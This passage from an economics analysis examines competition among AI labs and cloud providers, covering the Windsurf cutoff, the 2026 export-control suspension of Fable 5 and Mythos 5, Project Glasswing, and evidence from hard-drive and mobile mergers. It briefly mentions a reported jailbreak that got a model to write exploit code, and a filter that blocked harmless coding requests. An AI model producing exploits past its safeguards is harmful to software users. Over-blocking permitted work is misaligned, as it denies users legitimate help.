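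None of this lowers prices while compute is sold out. If the lab has only enough compute for 800 units, it will charge $11 whether or not the cloud company owns it. Customers benefit only when someone builds more capacity. With enough compute for 900 units, the price would fall to $10.50.

The case for deeper ties is therefore strongest on financing. Independent labs pay a lot for capital. Broadcom leases AI chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. A billion dollars of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. A large cloud company that could borrow at 5 per cent would save about $1.7 billion a year on $42 billion of debt, and could build more with the same money. But minority investors already supply much of this capital. Amazon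 has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Google about $33 billion, so full ownership would help Anthropic less than it would help a lab without such investors.

### What the authorities looked at

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which FTC staff published a year later, found that the cloud companies had gained shares, rights to revenue and varying degrees of consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud.

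The staff identified three possible harms to competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for a lab to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. The staff didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, dissented from part of the study.

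Anthropic's prospectus now supports some of these concerns. The company acknowledges that moving its work to other suppliers would be "costly, time-consuming", and that the arrangements give cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warns that they may prioritize their own compute needs and those of other labs they have invested in. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings describe what the cloud companies could do, not what they have done. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry as the agency's chair, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

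The British and European authorities asked the narrower question of whether any investor had gained enough control for the deal to count as a merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its jurisdiction, and in November that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave it no new merger to review, because Microsoft had held material influence, the lowest level of control that British law recognises, since 2019 and had not moved to a higher level.

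The European Commission also decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, though it later asked about the exclusivity terms. The decision was reasonable under merger law, and OpenAI's later deal with Amazon suggests that Microsoft lacked control. But a test of control can miss foreclosure, which depends on the cloud company's share of the lab's profits and on how scarce compute is.

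### Britain's cloud market

The CMA's separate investigation of the cloud market gives better evidence of how large suppliers of compute behave. In its final decision in July 2025, an independent panel found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of British customers' spending on basic cloud infrastructure, while Google had between 5 and 10 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed supplier in a year, and Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns above their cost of capital for several years.

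Customers stay with a cloud partly because of egress fees, which are charges for moving data out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a company with a million gigabytes would pay $50,000 to move them. Switching also costs more because engineers must rewrite programs that rely on one supplier's tools.

The panel calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5 per cent higher than in a competitive market. The 5 per cent figure is illustrative. The high returns and rare switching make some overcharge likely, but they don't establish its size.

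The panel's finding about Microsoft's software is the closest real example of foreclosure. Microsoft charges customers more to run products such as Windows Server on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Azure, and the panel found that this harmed competition. Microsoft owns both the software and Azure, which matches the full-ownership case in the example. By charging its rivals' customers more instead of refusing to supply them, Microsoft kept some revenue from those who stayed with a rival and gained cloud business from those who moved. A cloud company that wanted to favour its own lab would probably also raise the other labs' prices or deliver their chips later, rather than refuse to supply them.

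The panel recommended that the CMA consider, early in 2026, whether to investigate Amazon and Microsoft under a newer law that lets it set rules for individual companies with strategic market status. The panel imposed no remedies itself, and both companies rejected its findings. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether to regulate the two companies' cloud services as digital gatekeepers. Starting in January 2027, EU law will ban charges for switching cloud supplier.

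These remedies would do little for frontier labs, because an egress fee is trivial to a company that spends billions on compute. A lab's main barriers to switching are its long contracts and the work of adapting its software to a different chip. Anthropic reduces that work by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A smaller lab may not have enough engineers to support several kinds of chip.

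### Who gets scarce compute

In late 2025 Anthropic's coding tool became so popular that the company ran short of compute, limited free use and raised some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that demand still exceeded its supply. Some of the shortage came from its own choices, since less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. But a lab that must keep up with competitors can't easily move compute from research to customers.

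Anthropic responded by signing contracts with almost every company that had capacity. Its commitments, nearly all for compute, total $895.4 billion. Up to $397 billion of that, or 44 per cent, is with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all compete with it. Anthropic can spread its risk among these four suppliers because it can promise each of them tens of billions of dollars.

Prices have continued to fall. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The growing ties have not stopped labs from competing on price, although prices might have fallen faster if labs had paid less for compute.

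The contracts could lead to consolidation. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would still owe the money, and the companies best placed to rescue it would be the suppliers that already own part of it. For example, Amazon could waive its limit and convert its notes. A minority stake could then grow into the kind of ownership that makes foreclosure profitable.

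If cloud companies keep minority stakes in labs and continue to compete for their business, scarce compute will mostly go to the labs that can commit the most money for the longest time. If cloud companies take full control of labs, the labs they don't own will probably get compute later and pay more for it, at least until supply catches up with demand. The main alternative to the large clouds is the neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and can often bring capacity online sooner. Anthropic has already committed $50 billion to one neocloud, Fluidstack, and $41.3 billion to another, Lambda. A new lab without a wealthy backer would have to bid for the remaining capacity.

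## Losing access to the strongest models: Windsurf in 2025 and Anthropic's withdrawn models in 2026

A lab can cut off its customers, just as a cloud company can cut off a lab, and it can do so without changing its prices. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to The Next Web. Three days later nobody could buy it. Fable 5.1 had the same list price, and Fable 5.2 lowered it to $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An index of list prices would therefore not show the June withdrawal.

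### Limits other than price

Under eligibility rules, a lab may refuse to sell a model to its competitors, customers in certain countries, or customers who can't prove their profession. Usage limits restrict how much each customer can use. If a lab halves the use included in a $100-a-month subscription, a subscriber who always used the full allowance now pays twice as much per task.

A lab can also restrict what a model is used for. Fable 5 gave worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. This restriction may be for safety, but it also affects customers who might become competitors.

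Labs can delay a release or keep a model for their own staff. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Fable 5, for several weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Competition makes holding a model back more expensive. Suppose a lab has enough spare compute either to sell a new model, for a profit of $50 million a month, or to use it for research worth $60 million a month. If no competitor sells an equally good model, the lab keeps it internal. If one does, keeping it internal would also lose the lab $30 million a month from customers who leave. Releasing the model is then worth $80 million a month, so the lab releases it. A merger with that competitor would remove the pressure to release. A lab might also hold a model back for safety reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive mattered more.

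The demand curve from the merger simulation can be used to estimate roughly how much a withdrawal costs customers. Economists treat a withdrawn product as if its price had risen until nobody bought it. Lab A sold 1,000 units a day at $10 and lost 200 of those sales for every dollar it added to the price, so its sales would reach zero at $15. The loss to customers is half of $5 times 1,000, or $2,500 a day. The price rise after the simulated merger cost customers about $594 a day for each lab's product, so losing A's model for a day costs them about as much as four days of higher prices on one lab's product. If A and B both withdrew their models, customers would lose $6,250 a day, more than twice as much as losing A's alone, because they could no longer switch from one to the other.

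### Dependence and concentration

Some of the harm from a withdrawal would occur however many competitors a lab had. If a company's software works only with Claude, it stops working when Claude is withdrawn, and 50 other labs wouldn't help until engineers had adapted it. Concentration causes a different harm, when customers are ready to switch but can't find a comparable model or the remaining suppliers lack the capacity to serve them. If a customer has already set up every available alternative, any losses it still suffers can't be due to dependence on one supplier.

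The table shows how the number of equal-sized, comparable suppliers affects such a customer. If one of *N* suppliers withdraws, each of the others must expand its capacity by a fraction 1/(*N* − 1) to serve everybody. The other columns use invented probabilities. They assume that each supplier has a 20 per cent chance of refusing this customer in a given year, independently of the others. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance of an event that stops all of them, such as a government order.

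| Comparable suppliers | Extra capacity each remaining supplier needs | Chance that all refuse | Chance of losing all, with a common event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 14% | Under 0.001% | 5.0% |

Going from eight suppliers to four barely changes the chance of losing them all, but it more than doubles the spare capacity the others need if one is lost, which matters a lot when compute is scarce. Going from four to two makes both much worse. The last column stays at or above 5 per cent however many suppliers there are, because they all share the same risk.

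### Windsurf

Windsurf made a code editor whose users could choose between AI models from several labs to write and change software. In early June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet capacity it sold directly to Windsurf. Windsurf described the effects in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, still publishes.

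At the time, OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that these reports were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He added that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

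The shortage may explain why Anthropic had to turn someone away, but the takeover better explains why it chose Windsurf. Techzine (2025) reported that Windsurf had offered to pay for the full capacity, and Windsurf was still independent when Anthropic refused. The American Bazaar noted that three rival coding tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. Cursor also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, but kept its supply.

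Windsurf soon found other companies to host the older Claude models, but at first they could not meet demand. It stopped offering these models directly to free and trial users, who could keep using Claude only by opening their own Anthropic account and paying for each token. Even paying users needed such an account for Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf also cut the rate it charged for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. In *Gloves off, knives out*, a user called davidsj expected to have to switch coding tools or finally try Gemini. There are no public figures on how many users left.

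OpenAI's purchase fell through. In July, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers, according to The National Law Review. Cognition, which makes Devin, then bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users could use Claude Sonnet 4 without their own Anthropic account. Anthropic was adding capacity that summer, but the timing fits Kaplan's explanation, since OpenAI was no longer going to own Windsurf.

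Windsurf lost access because of an expected merger that never happened. Regulators reviewing a merger usually consider whether the merged company would stop supplying its competitors. Here, a competitor of the expected buyer stopped supplying the target, and Windsurf's users lost a model.

Three labs sold strong coding models in mid-2025. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been the only two, Windsurf would have had only OpenAI's models to offer. With four or eight labs, it could have offered several alternatives, but people who specifically wanted Claude would still have had to go elsewhere. Claude's lead in Fradkin's data on coding tools that spring suggests there were many such people. Anthropic would also have had less reason to refuse to supply Windsurf if there had been more labs, because Windsurf could have replaced Claude more easily and Anthropic would still have lost the revenue.

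### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either version. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls.

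The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Older Claude models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company found in tests that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than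 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Fable 5 returned on 1 July on Anthropic's own services, and soon afterwards on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Access was narrower than before. Subscribers could initially spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for all use of it after 7 July, but later postponed this to 12 July. The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passed these to its older model Opus 4.8.

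The withdrawal affected far more people than the order required. It interrupted service for companies that had connected the models to internal tools, customer systems or automated agents, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to look for hidden connections and reroute them. In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, the head of 63SATS Cybertech, an Indian security company, said that Indian firms would go back to older testing tools and manual code reviews, and take weeks instead of hours to fix flaws. But he also said that banks and financial technology firms were still designing systems around the models. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic damage in Europe because Fable 5 had been on sale for only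 three days.

Customers who switched often paid less. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, well below Fable 5. But they lost access to the stronger model and had to spend time moving. Some developers went to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a breakdown of OpenRouter traffic, puts Anthropic's share at 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's launch and 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June. Its daily figures show GLM's share rising from a little over 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

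The suspension caused only part of that shift. Anthropic's share had been 19.1 per cent before Fable 5 came out, so about half of its fall was the end of a launch surge. On 16 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, which would have attracted users anyway. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its AI work to GLM and Kimi that month because its bills were soaring. Its chief executive said this and other steps had cut AI spending nearly in half, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*.

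Business customers mostly stayed with Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5 per cent of US businesses in its data paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026). The company still warns investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

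If there had been only two comparable suppliers, the other lab would have needed enough spare compute to double its output. With eight, each of the other seven would have needed to produce about a seventh more, and the withdrawal would probably have looked like a long service outage. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously offered to the public, and there may have been no equal substitute for the hardest tasks. That lack of choice would have come from Anthropic's lead over other labs, which they could be expected to close, rather than from a merger.

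Having more American labs would have done little to protect foreign customers from the US government. OpenAI also had to let the government preview its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July. Eight US labs under the same authority share the 5 per cent risk in the table, so for customers in Europe or India, the number of countries with strong models matters as well as the number of companies. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that the ban alarmed European and Canadian leaders.

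### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already limited access to a strong model by choice. In April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead it gave access to a group including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in free use. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, two and a half times what Fable 5 later cost.

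The security argument is that a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to fix as many as possible, which takes time. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. If defenders had the model first, they could fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable one.

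That head start was likely to be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking, reporting and fixing them had become the harder work, so giving more people the model would not by itself have made software proportionally safer.

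Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, that the project could break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google could secure its browser before smaller browser makers did, and CrowdStrike could use the model while smaller security firms could not. When similar models became widely available, the excluded companies would be more exposed to attack. Singh also warned that partners who share technical information might align their behaviour in other ways. She questioned the security justification too, because OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and the feared large-scale harm never came.

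US law generally lets a company acting alone choose its customers, so the strength of the Section 1 argument depends on whether the partners agreed among themselves to exclude others. Anthropic's announcements describe its own choice of partners and a commitment by the partners to share what they learn "to the extent they're able". They don't mention partners having a say in who else gets access. Singh suggested asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned collaboration. This would be useful whether or not the partners had agreed to exclude others. The department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies working together on medical supplies. A letter could limit what the partners share, how long they have exclusive access, and whether they may use the model to improve products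 they sell.

The selection rule favours large companies. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible for security, but a small company competing with a partner would seldom qualify. In October Anthropic opened its strongest models to security professionals who pass checks, with three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into the same programme. Smaller firms could then apply, six months after the first partners began.

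If a second lab had been equally capable, an excluded company could have asked it for access, and with four or eight such labs it would probably have found one willing to admit it. A merger of two such labs would leave excluded companies with one list of approved partners to apply to instead of two. But extra suppliers also make a security restriction harder to maintain. If each lab independently had a 10 per cent chance of releasing such a model without adequate safeguards, the chance that none would do so would be 81 per cent with two labs, 66 per cent with four and 43 per cent with eight. So for Glasswing, unlike the two withdrawals, having fewer suppliers could reduce the risk of an unsafe release while increasing the risk that companies are shut out.

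### When an open-weight model is good enough

An open-weight model that is some months behind can replace a withdrawn one if its extra mistakes cost less than the customer saves. Suppose the closed model completes 90% of tasks and costs $10 per task, while the open one completes 70% and costs $1. The open model saves $9 per task but fails 20 percentage points more often, so it is the better choice if fixing a failed task costs less than $45 ($9 divided by 0.2). That may be true of sorting customer emails, where a person can correct a mistake in a minute, but it is unlikely to be true of changing a bank's payment software, where one undetected error could cost thousands of dollars.

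During the June suspension, an open model only had to compare well with the best closed model still on sale. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth of about 500 models in one test of roughly 9,000 practical problems, ahead of Google's models. It also detected vulnerabilities better than Claude Code in a test by Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools. Its price per token, a sixth of GPT-5.5's, overstates the saving. On one task it used about 42,000 tokens and GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so the task would cost 44 per cent as much with GLM-5.2. Some developers built working software with it over a weekend, while others complained that it kept repeating itself without making progress.

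In cybersecurity, a defender's model should be compared with the one attackers use. A defender with the same open-weight models as the attackers can look for the same flaws, but if attackers get a stronger model, a defender who is months behind may miss the flaws they find. This is why an open model was a poor substitute for Mythos Preview, even though Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the flaws in Amazon's report.

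Open-weight models are also harder to withdraw, because customers can keep their copy whatever the developer or its government later decides. Customers have no guarantee, though, that the developer will publish the next version. A company that rents an open model from a host can lose that service, but many other hosts may offer the same model, so switching usually takes little work.

Few companies had this kind of backup through specialist platforms in mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported that, in Ramp's data, 6.1 per cent of the businesses paying for AI in July were customers of platforms that provide access to open-weight models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. The figures exclude companies that run open models on their own machines, so the share with a working alternative was probably somewhat higher.

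## Hard disk drives and mobile networks: what earlier consolidation did to prices and investment

No two frontier labs have merged so far, so the evidence on the effects of consolidation comes from older industries. Hard disk drives improved at a pace similar to that of AI models, and the number of makers fell from about a dozen to three between 1996 and 2016. Mobile phone networks went from four operators to three in some countries while others kept four, so economists can compare the two groups, which they can't do with a single worldwide industry like hard drives.

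### How a dozen drive makers became three

A hard disk drive stores data on spinning magnetic disks. Drive makers roughly doubled the data they could fit on a square inch of disk every year, a pattern known as Kryder's Law. Each company had to refit its production lines every few quarters to keep up, but it could not charge more for its brand. Computer manufacturers bought the cheapest drive of reasonable quality and kept a second supplier in reserve.

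Hachman (2004), in *Analysts*, described a disk drive industry that should have been thriving but had let cut-throat competition drag it down. Analysts thought it had too many companies, and none was ready to give up. Those that did leave often sold to a rival. Hitachi, for example, paid IBM $2.05 billion for 70 per cent of a disk drive joint venture, according to Datamation.

Industry veterans explained the mergers in two ways. Reggie Murray, founder of the drive maker Ministor, told Igami and Uetake for *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2016) that "most mergers were to kill competitors, because it's cheaper to buy them". Currie Munce of HGST, Hitachi's drive business, said that improvements were getting harder and the industry had to pool its talent. The same two explanations could apply to licence-and-hire deals in AI.

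The last round of mergers cut the number of hard disk drive makers from five to three. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rose from 2,459 in 2011 to 3,832 in 2013, a little above the 3,333 that three companies of equal size would produce. Regulators in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe cleared Western Digital's purchase of HGST, but China's commerce ministry nearly blocked it in 2012.

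### A model in which companies choose to merge

In Igami and Uetake's model, companies decide whether and when to merge, whereas a standard merger simulation takes the merger as given. Each month, at most one company is randomly chosen to act. An existing company can close, invest in innovation, offer to buy a rival or carry on as before, and an outsider, if chosen, can enter the industry. Innovation raises a company's productivity by one level, which lowers its costs. A merged company starts at the higher of the two companies' productivity levels and on average gains one more level, because its engineers combine what they know. All the companies then sell drives and earn the month's profit.

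Each choice depends on what the company expects its rivals to do for years afterwards, which is usually too hard to calculate. Igami and Uetake simplify the problem by assuming that demand for hard disks ends in December 2025. No company has anything to gain in the final month, so the researchers can work out the best move in the month before, and so on back to 1996. Hard disks are still on sale a year after that date. Assuming a later end date would probably increase the estimated harm from a monopoly, because most of that harm comes late.

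Igami and Uetake use worldwide sales data from TrendFocus, a research firm, to estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the price of a gigabyte cuts the quantity sold by about 1 per cent. They then infer costs from market shares, assuming that each maker chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given. Under that assumption, a maker's margin equals its market share divided by the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.05, a maker with 40 per cent of the market has a margin of 38 per cent and a maker with 10 per cent has a margin of just under 10 per cent, so the larger one must have lower costs.

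Igami and Uetake estimate the costs of innovating and merging from how often companies did each. If companies merged often for little extra profit, merging must have cost little. These estimates rely on few events, since the 2016 data contain six mergers, five closures, one new entrant and about 25 investments in innovation. But the model does pass some checks. In their 2019 slides, its predicted profit margins have a correlation of 0.75 with those in Western Digital's accounts and 0.51 with those in Seagate's.

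### Where extra rivals stop spurring innovation

In the estimated model, a company's chance of investing in innovation rises steeply as the number of makers goes from one to three. A monopolist has little reason to replace its own product, but two or three rivals each want to get ahead before the others do. Igami and Uetake find that the chance levels off beyond three or four makers. Productive companies still invest more as rivals are added, and so do most companies in the early years. Weak companies in the late years often invest less because they expect to close.

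The plateau suggests that an authority gains little by keeping more than a few makers in the market. Igami and Uetake tested this by simulating rules under which the authority blocks every merger once a set number of makers remains. A threshold of three allows a merger that takes the market from four makers to three, but blocks any further merger. This is close to what the FTC did in high-tech markets between 1996 and 2011. It blocked none of the mergers that took a market from five significant competitors to four, a third of those from four to three, and all of those from three to two or from two to one.

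| Makers left when blocking starts | Mergers | Closures | Innovations | Consumers' benefit | Makers' profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never block) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 45.5 | −24.1% | +118.5% | −14.6% |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 47.8 | −7.4% | +32.7% | −4.7% |
| 3 (actual policy) | 4.2 | 7.7 | 48.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 49.4 | +0.5% | −3.1% | +0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 49.9 | +0.7% | −5.3% | +0.3% |
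| 6 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 50.5 | +0.7% | −5.6% | +0.2% |

The counts of mergers, closures and innovations come from the 2019 version. The percentages come from the 2016 version and compare each rule with actual policy. A merger down to one maker more than doubles the industry's profits, while consumers lose a quarter of their benefit, so companies have a strong incentive to seek it. The consumer figure understates the harm because the calculation discounts later years heavily. If every year counts equally, consumers lose about 80 per cent of their benefit.

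Blocking mergers before the industry is down to three companies achieves little. Raising the threshold from three to five prevents about one merger but leads to about one more closure. Companies that can't sell themselves to a rival shut down instead, and the prospect of a sale no longer encourages them to keep investing. Igami and Uetake also simulated a dishonest policy, in which the authority promises never to block a merger and then blocks them once only three companies remain. This produced more than twice the welfare gain of the best honest rule, but an authority could deceive an industry this way only once.

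The 2016 draft put the best threshold at five, while the version Igami and Uetake published in 2020 concludes that three is about right. The differences between thresholds of three or more are too small for that disagreement to mean much, and every version rejects mergers that would leave only one or two firms. The 2016 draft also takes the yearly doubling of storage density as given, so its percentages leave out any slowdown that having fewer makers might cause.

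Another simulation gives the opposite result. In Hollenbeck's 2019 model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises it, mergers hurt customers at first but encourage new companies to enter and invest, and in the long run innovation and consumer welfare are substantially higher than without mergers. The results differ largely because of entry. Hardly anyone was still starting a disk drive company after 1996, and even the most permissive rule in the table produces only 0.1 new entrants on average. A strict merger policy has greater drawbacks in markets where people found start-ups in the hope of selling them.

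### Mobile networks in 33 countries

*Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2017) studied prices and investment in 33 OECD countries between 2002 and 2014, concentrating on the years from 2006. It measured prices by the cheapest tariff that each country's two largest operators offered to light, medium and heavy users, and investment by operators' capital spending on equipment such as masts. It then compared countries where the number of operators or their market shares changed with countries where neither changed, after allowing for worldwide trends.

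The effect of market concentration on prices is hard to isolate because an operator with low prices gains customers, which in turn changes concentration. To get around this, Genakos and colleagues used the fees that operators charge one another for connecting calls. Regulators often let newcomers charge higher fees than established operators, which helped the newcomers grow without directly changing the large operators' tariffs.

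The study found that a rise of 1,000 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index raised bills by 20.4 per cent and each operator's capital spending by 24.1 per cent. It modelled a typical merger as four equal operators becoming three, which adds about 800 points and implies bills 16.3 per cent higher and capital spending per operator 19.3 per cent higher. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the increase in bills after such a merger is wide, from 7.9 to 24.7 per cent.

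Those headline figures depend on assumptions about a hypothetical merger. US agencies would assume that the merged company keeps all its customers, giving it half the market. That adds 1,250 points to the concentration index and implies a price rise of 25.5 per cent. Real mergers usually involved smaller operators. For the 2013 merger in Austria, which also took the market from four operators to three, Genakos and colleagues predicted that prices would rise by 6.6 per cent and investment per operator by 13.3 per cent. For a Dutch merger in 2007, they predicted rises of 3.7 per cent in prices and 7.5 per cent in investment per operator. A separate study of the Dutch merger estimated a price rise of 10 to 17 per cent, although some of its results disappeared once it allowed for the country's existing trend.

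Genakos and colleagues also found that each operator's exit raised prices by only 4.3 per cent, while each new entry lowered them by 9.3 per cent. This may be because authorities often attach conditions to mergers, and an entrant may have to undercut everyone to win customers. Free undercut France's three established operators when it became the fourth in 2012. They barely changed the prices of their main brands but launched cheap new ones in response, and customers gained mostly by switching to those. A price index of the main brands would have missed most of the benefit. An index of existing AI models could mislead in the same way, since labs also compete by launching new ones.

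### Why total investment may not rise

If four operators each spend 100 a year, they spend 400 in total. If a merger leaves three operators and each spends 19.3 per cent more, the total falls to 358, about a tenth less. Each would have to spend a third more to keep the total at 400.

Genakos and colleagues also estimated the effect on total investment by all of a country's mobile operators. Their best estimate is a 12 per cent rise for each 1,000-point increase in market concentration, but the margin of error is so large that the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The country-level data contain far fewer observations than the operator-level data and lack spending figures for some small companies. *A Review of the Empirical Evidence on the Effects of Market Concentration*, from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, concludes with more confidence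 that wireless mergers raised investment by the industry as well as by individual companies.

Lower total investment could still give customers better service. If two operators each put a mast on the same hill, they pay twice for coverage that one mast could provide. But they can share a mast without merging. When the European Commission blocked a merger of the British operators Three and O2 in 2016, it worried that the merged company would have less interest in the existing sharing agreements, which other operators relied on. It also found the promised savings uncertain and, at best, some years away, while the loss of competition would have been immediate.

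Operators do not necessarily invest higher profits in the network either. A 1,000-point rise in concentration raised an operator's profit, before interest, tax and depreciation, by 48.1 per cent, twice the percentage increase in its capital spending. Profits were also much larger than capital spending to begin with, so an average operator's profit would rise by about $186 million a quarter and its capital spending by about $40 million, only about a fifth of the extra profit. This calculation is rough because it applies the percentages to simple averages, but it is a reason not to assume that a merged lab would spend most of its extra profit on better models or on safety.

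Capital spending also shows only what a company puts in. In *Mergers and Innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2018) studied the disk drive industry's consolidation from five makers to three using R&D spending, patents, the number of new products and the cost of storage to users. Measuring both spending and results lets an economist tell whether a company is researching more or just spending more for the same results. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a lab's training budget with how fast its models improve.

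### What economists expected from T-Mobile and Sprint

In 2011 and 2014, US authorities stopped attempted mergers that would have cut the number of national mobile operators from four to three. In February 2020 a federal court allowed T-Mobile, the third largest, to buy Sprint, the fourth largest, over the objections of New York and other states.

T-Mobile and Sprint promised that their $26.5 billion merger would bring a fast 5G network, more jobs, savings of $6 billion a year and no price rises, according to PYMNTS's *The Implausible Promises of a T-Mobile-Sprint Merger*. The American Antitrust Institute (2018) predicted higher retail and wholesale prices, slower innovation and tacit coordination among the three remaining operators. Days after the ruling, Economides, Kwoka and five other economists (2020) warned of higher prices and lower quality, and doubted that the official remedy would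 work. Wallsten (2019), in *Written Testimony of Scott Wallsten, PhD*, told Congress that nobody could be certain of the merger's effects, because that required predicting the future both with and without it.

The Justice Department shared some of the critics' concerns and accepted, in a court filing quoted by TechFreedom, that losing a fourth national operator would remove competition. Its solution was for DISH, a satellite television company, to become the new fourth operator. DISH would buy Sprint's prepaid business for $1.4 billion, get access to about 20,000 cell sites and 400 shops, and sell service over T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. According to CircleID's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Selective Statistics About Our Great Wireless Marketplace* (2024), the court thought it "highly unlikely" that T-Mobile's managers would stop competing hard once the company was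 nearer in size to AT&T and Verizon.

### What happened after the merger

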